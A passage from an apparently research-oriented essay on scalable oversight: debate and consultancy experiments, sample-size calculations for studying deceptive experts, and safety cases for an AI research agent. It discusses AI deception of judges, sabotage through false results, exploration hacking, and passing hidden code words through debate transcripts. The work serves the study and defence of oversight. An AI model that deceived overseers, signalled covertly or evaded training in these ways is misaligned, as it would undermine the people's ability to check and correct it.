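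A bounty pays for discovering a strategy rather than for steady work, so it can attract people who would never join a long study. But judges were wrong in 16% of Michael and colleagues' debates, so a bounty for a single win would often reward luck. If the rules required at least six wins in ten debates with different judges, a liar who won 16% of the time would collect the bounty only about once in 500 attempts. A large bounty also gives the liar a reason to offer the judge or the opponent a share, so researchers would have to prevent contact outside the debate.

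### Letting the expert choose which answer to defend

Experts who are assigned an answer to defend can't choose to lie only on the questions where lying would work, as a real deceiver could. Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy* proposes letting an AI system choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a version of this with language models as both experts and judges. They took ordinary consultancies and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, rather than offering the expert a choice. The model was right on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions with images.

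Judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which an opponent argues against the expert's preferred answer. With an opponent present, judges did much better when the expert was wrong and slightly worse when it was right.

The experts in this experiment were defending their own mistakes, so the experiment shows how a weak judge can reinforce an expert's errors but provides little evidence about deception. In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that the results don't show whether a model trained to convince would do best by arguing for the answer it believes.

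A version with human experts could test this, because someone who has read the story usually knows the right answer. Suppose an expert earns $1 if the judge accepts the right answer and $B$ dollars if the judge accepts the wrong one. Honest consultants convinced about 88% of Michael and colleagues' judges. An expert who expects a lie to work with probability $q$, and cares only about average earnings, will therefore lie when

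$$qB > 0.88.$$

With $B = 2$, lying pays whenever the expert expects at least a 44% chance of success. Researchers could ask experts to write down this chance, $q$, before choosing whether to lie. Passing up lies they expect to pay would suggest residual honesty, while telling nearly all of them would count against it. Some experts may pass up these lies because they dislike risk, so researchers should also offer them gambles with the same odds and no lie.

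Letting experts choose which answer to defend shows how willing they are to lie, which assigning lies can't do, but it makes lies harder to compare with truths. Judges in Kenton and colleagues' study did worse with wrong answers that the consultant had chosen than with wrong answers in general. The researchers suspect that the consultant made its mistakes on harder questions. A human study could avoid this problem by assigning answers at random on half the questions and letting experts choose their answers on the rest.

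An experiment in which human experts choose when to lie would need a different standard of success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a more ordinary situation, in which judges know that a model is usually right. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions in their first study correctly. Neither of the two simple aids they tested across their studies helped overall, though showing judges arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. They recommend checking whether a method beats simply deferring to the model. If human experts tell the truth 80% of the time, a judge who believes everything will be right 80% of the time, so a method that reaches 78% has made judges less accurate.

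*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure and proposes using the difference between the expert's score when telling the truth and when lying. Recchia and colleagues say the aim is to assess how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. A rough version compares how often judges accept right and wrong answers. In Michael and colleagues' study of human experts, judges in consultancy accepted 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 48 points. In debate they accepted 84% and 16%, a gap of 68 points. Liars who hold back inflate this measure too, because judges accept fewer wrong answers when the lies are weaker.

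### Measuring what liars hold back

Researchers could look for holding back in at least four ways:

| Measure | Result that supports residual honesty | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the bonus at random | Lies succeed more often with a larger bonus, but honest arguments don't | Neither improves, or both improve equally |
| Ask liars what they withheld | They describe lies they thought would work but felt uneasy telling | They withheld nothing, or only lies they expected to fail |
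| Have a second team look for better lies | The new lies deceive more judges, and the team can't improve honest arguments as much | The team can't beat the original lies |
| Compare people who report discomfort with those who don't | Uncomfortable people deceive less but persuade as well when honest | Both groups deceive equally well, or uncomfortable people do worse in both roles |

None of these results is decisive. Lying well may take more effort than telling the truth, so a bonus could improve only the lies even if nobody had scruples. If a bonus changes nothing, it may be too small, or the liars may have scruples that money can't remove. Recchia and colleagues randomly varied whether judges' pay depended on the quality of their answers, and a study of liars could use the same design.

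Researchers should ask participants who were told to lie what they withheld before the judge decides, because someone who has just lost has a reason to claim that scruples held them back. Some participants will still exaggerate their honesty, and others will be embarrassed to admit that they thought of a better lie and didn't use it. Researchers can try the withheld lies on new judges to see whether they would have worked. But researchers shouldn't announce in advance that they will pay for withheld lies, or participants will save their best ones.

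Researchers could test the second team's lies on new judges instead of guessing which missed lies would have worked. They would also need to test the original lies on new judges. Suppose every lie has a 40% chance of fooling any judge, and the team revises only lies that failed. The revised lies will then succeed 40% of the time, up from zero, even if the revisions made them no better.

In a debate, an honest opponent also has to answer each new lie, which makes the test labor-intensive. A second team with the same scruples as the first will leave out the same lies.

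Lying badly may cause discomfort, so researchers should measure discomfort before the first session. They would also need more people than the debate studies had. With 19 participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between discomfort and success only if the correlation is about 0.6 or higher, which would be very strong. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 people.

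### How many sessions the bonus experiment needs

Suppose researchers randomly offer a bonus in half of all dishonest consultancies, and want to detect a rise in successful deception from $p_1 = 0.40$ to $p_2 = 0.55$. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of sessions needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

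where $\bar p = 0.475$ is the average of the two rates. This gives about 173 sessions in each group, or 346 altogether. Dividing the roughly 48 dishonest consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study into two groups of 24 would give only about an 18% chance of detecting the rise.

The study would also need honest consultancies, since judges who knew every consultant was lying would choose the other answer. The 346 dishonest sessions and an equal number of honest ones would total 692, about seven times the 96 human consultancies that Michael and colleagues collected. They took about seven months to collect 413 sessions of all kinds, so at that pace the experiment would last about a year.

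Showing that the bonus improves lies more than it improves honest arguments requires even more data. If honest consultants stay at 88% with or without the bonus, detecting a 15-point difference between the two effects requires about 244 sessions in each of the four groups, or 976 in total.

These figures assume that sessions are independent, but people differ in skill. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Researchers can limit the problem by having each liar and each judge take part in sessions with and without the bonus. But a liar who finds a good trick while working for the bonus may keep using it in the other sessions, which would hide some of the bonus's effect. Comparing judges' final probabilities instead of their choices should reduce the number of sessions needed, because a lie that lowers a judge's confidence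 in the truth from 95% to 55% has had an effect even if the judge still chooses correctly.

### What researchers can't ethically or practically reproduce

No ethics committee should allow an experiment in which a successful lie makes a judge lose their savings or take the wrong medicine. Researchers can let judges lose a small bonus, and they normally have to warn judges that some experts will lie. The judges' consent probably makes instructed adversaries stronger, but it also makes it hard to learn how those adversaries would behave if a judge could really get hurt.

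Paying people to lie successfully gives them a reason to win, but it doesn't give them alien goals. Researchers can partly imitate a hidden aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers AI debaters that are honest and follow the rules while the transcript discloses information that it shouldn't. Researchers could pay a human debater to argue honestly while passing a code word to a confederate who reads the debate. This would test whether judges notice that particular trick. Because the researchers would have chosen the goal and when to act on it, the test wouldn't show which goals an AI system might have or how long it would wait before acting on them.

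### What human studies could add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate, keep training it during use, and run it in an isolated data centre where a few errors couldn't do much harm.

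Their argument depends on human judges making few systematic errors, and they suggest testing this with trial debates. Random errors matter much less. If judges choose wrongly in 16% of debates and the errors fall evenly across questions, the true answer still wins 84% of the time on every question, so training rewards it. If judges are instead always wrong on 16% of questions, training rewards false answers to those questions. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers need several judges on each question to tell them apart.

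Strong adversaries matter here because some biases may cause errors only when somebody exploits them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that trial debates could miss unknown biases, and a bounty would give people a reason to look for them. Buhl and colleagues also raise two problems that better liars wouldn't solve. Nobody knows how rare systematic errors need to be, and judges who do well on mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, may do badly on questions researchers can't check.

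Human studies would also have to resemble the proposed debates more closely. Buhl and colleagues have in mind a format in which one debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each claim is, and the judge rules only on the last, narrow question. Judges' accuracy in open-ended debates about stories is weak evidence of how accurate those rulings would be. Human liars could test this format by changing the meaning of a word between claims, as they did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Buhl and colleagues say the format doesn't prevent such shifts.

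Recent work on human judges leaves much of this open. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy on questions about scientific discoveries rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper's claim that the benefit transfers has no statistical support (p = 1.0). The percentages are consistent with only about 90 judgments in each comparison.

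*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies two specific error rates that human studies could measure. It analyses a person checking one AI system's answer over several rounds, much as in a consultancy. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Researchers have to supply both rates for each application.

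Liars who hold back could make the first rate look too low. Suppose a study finds that checks pass 10% of false claims and that people carry out 20% of checks wrongly. In the worst case a false claim survives a round 30% of the time and, if rounds are independent, survives three rounds 2.7% of the time. If a determined liar could get 30% of false claims past the checks, the last figure would be 12.5%. (The rates are invented.)

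Human studies can't support other parts of the safety case, which depend on how AI systems learn. The company has to show that training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy, and that the agent's error rate stays low as its work changes. It also has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce them. This resembles holding back, and some of the checks Buhl and colleagues suggest would involve looking for reward the model could have earned but didn't, much as a second team would look for better lies. But a person's reasons for withholding a lie aren't evidence of how likely a model is to avoid high-reward strategies in this way.

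Experiments on models are the more direct way to study training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model judges a stronger one during training. The paper does not explain in detail why debate keeps the judge's performance stable or why accuracy eventually stops improving, and it acknowledges that its setup differs in important ways from people overseeing superhuman AI. Researchers could test one of those differences by showing the trained models' arguments to human judges.
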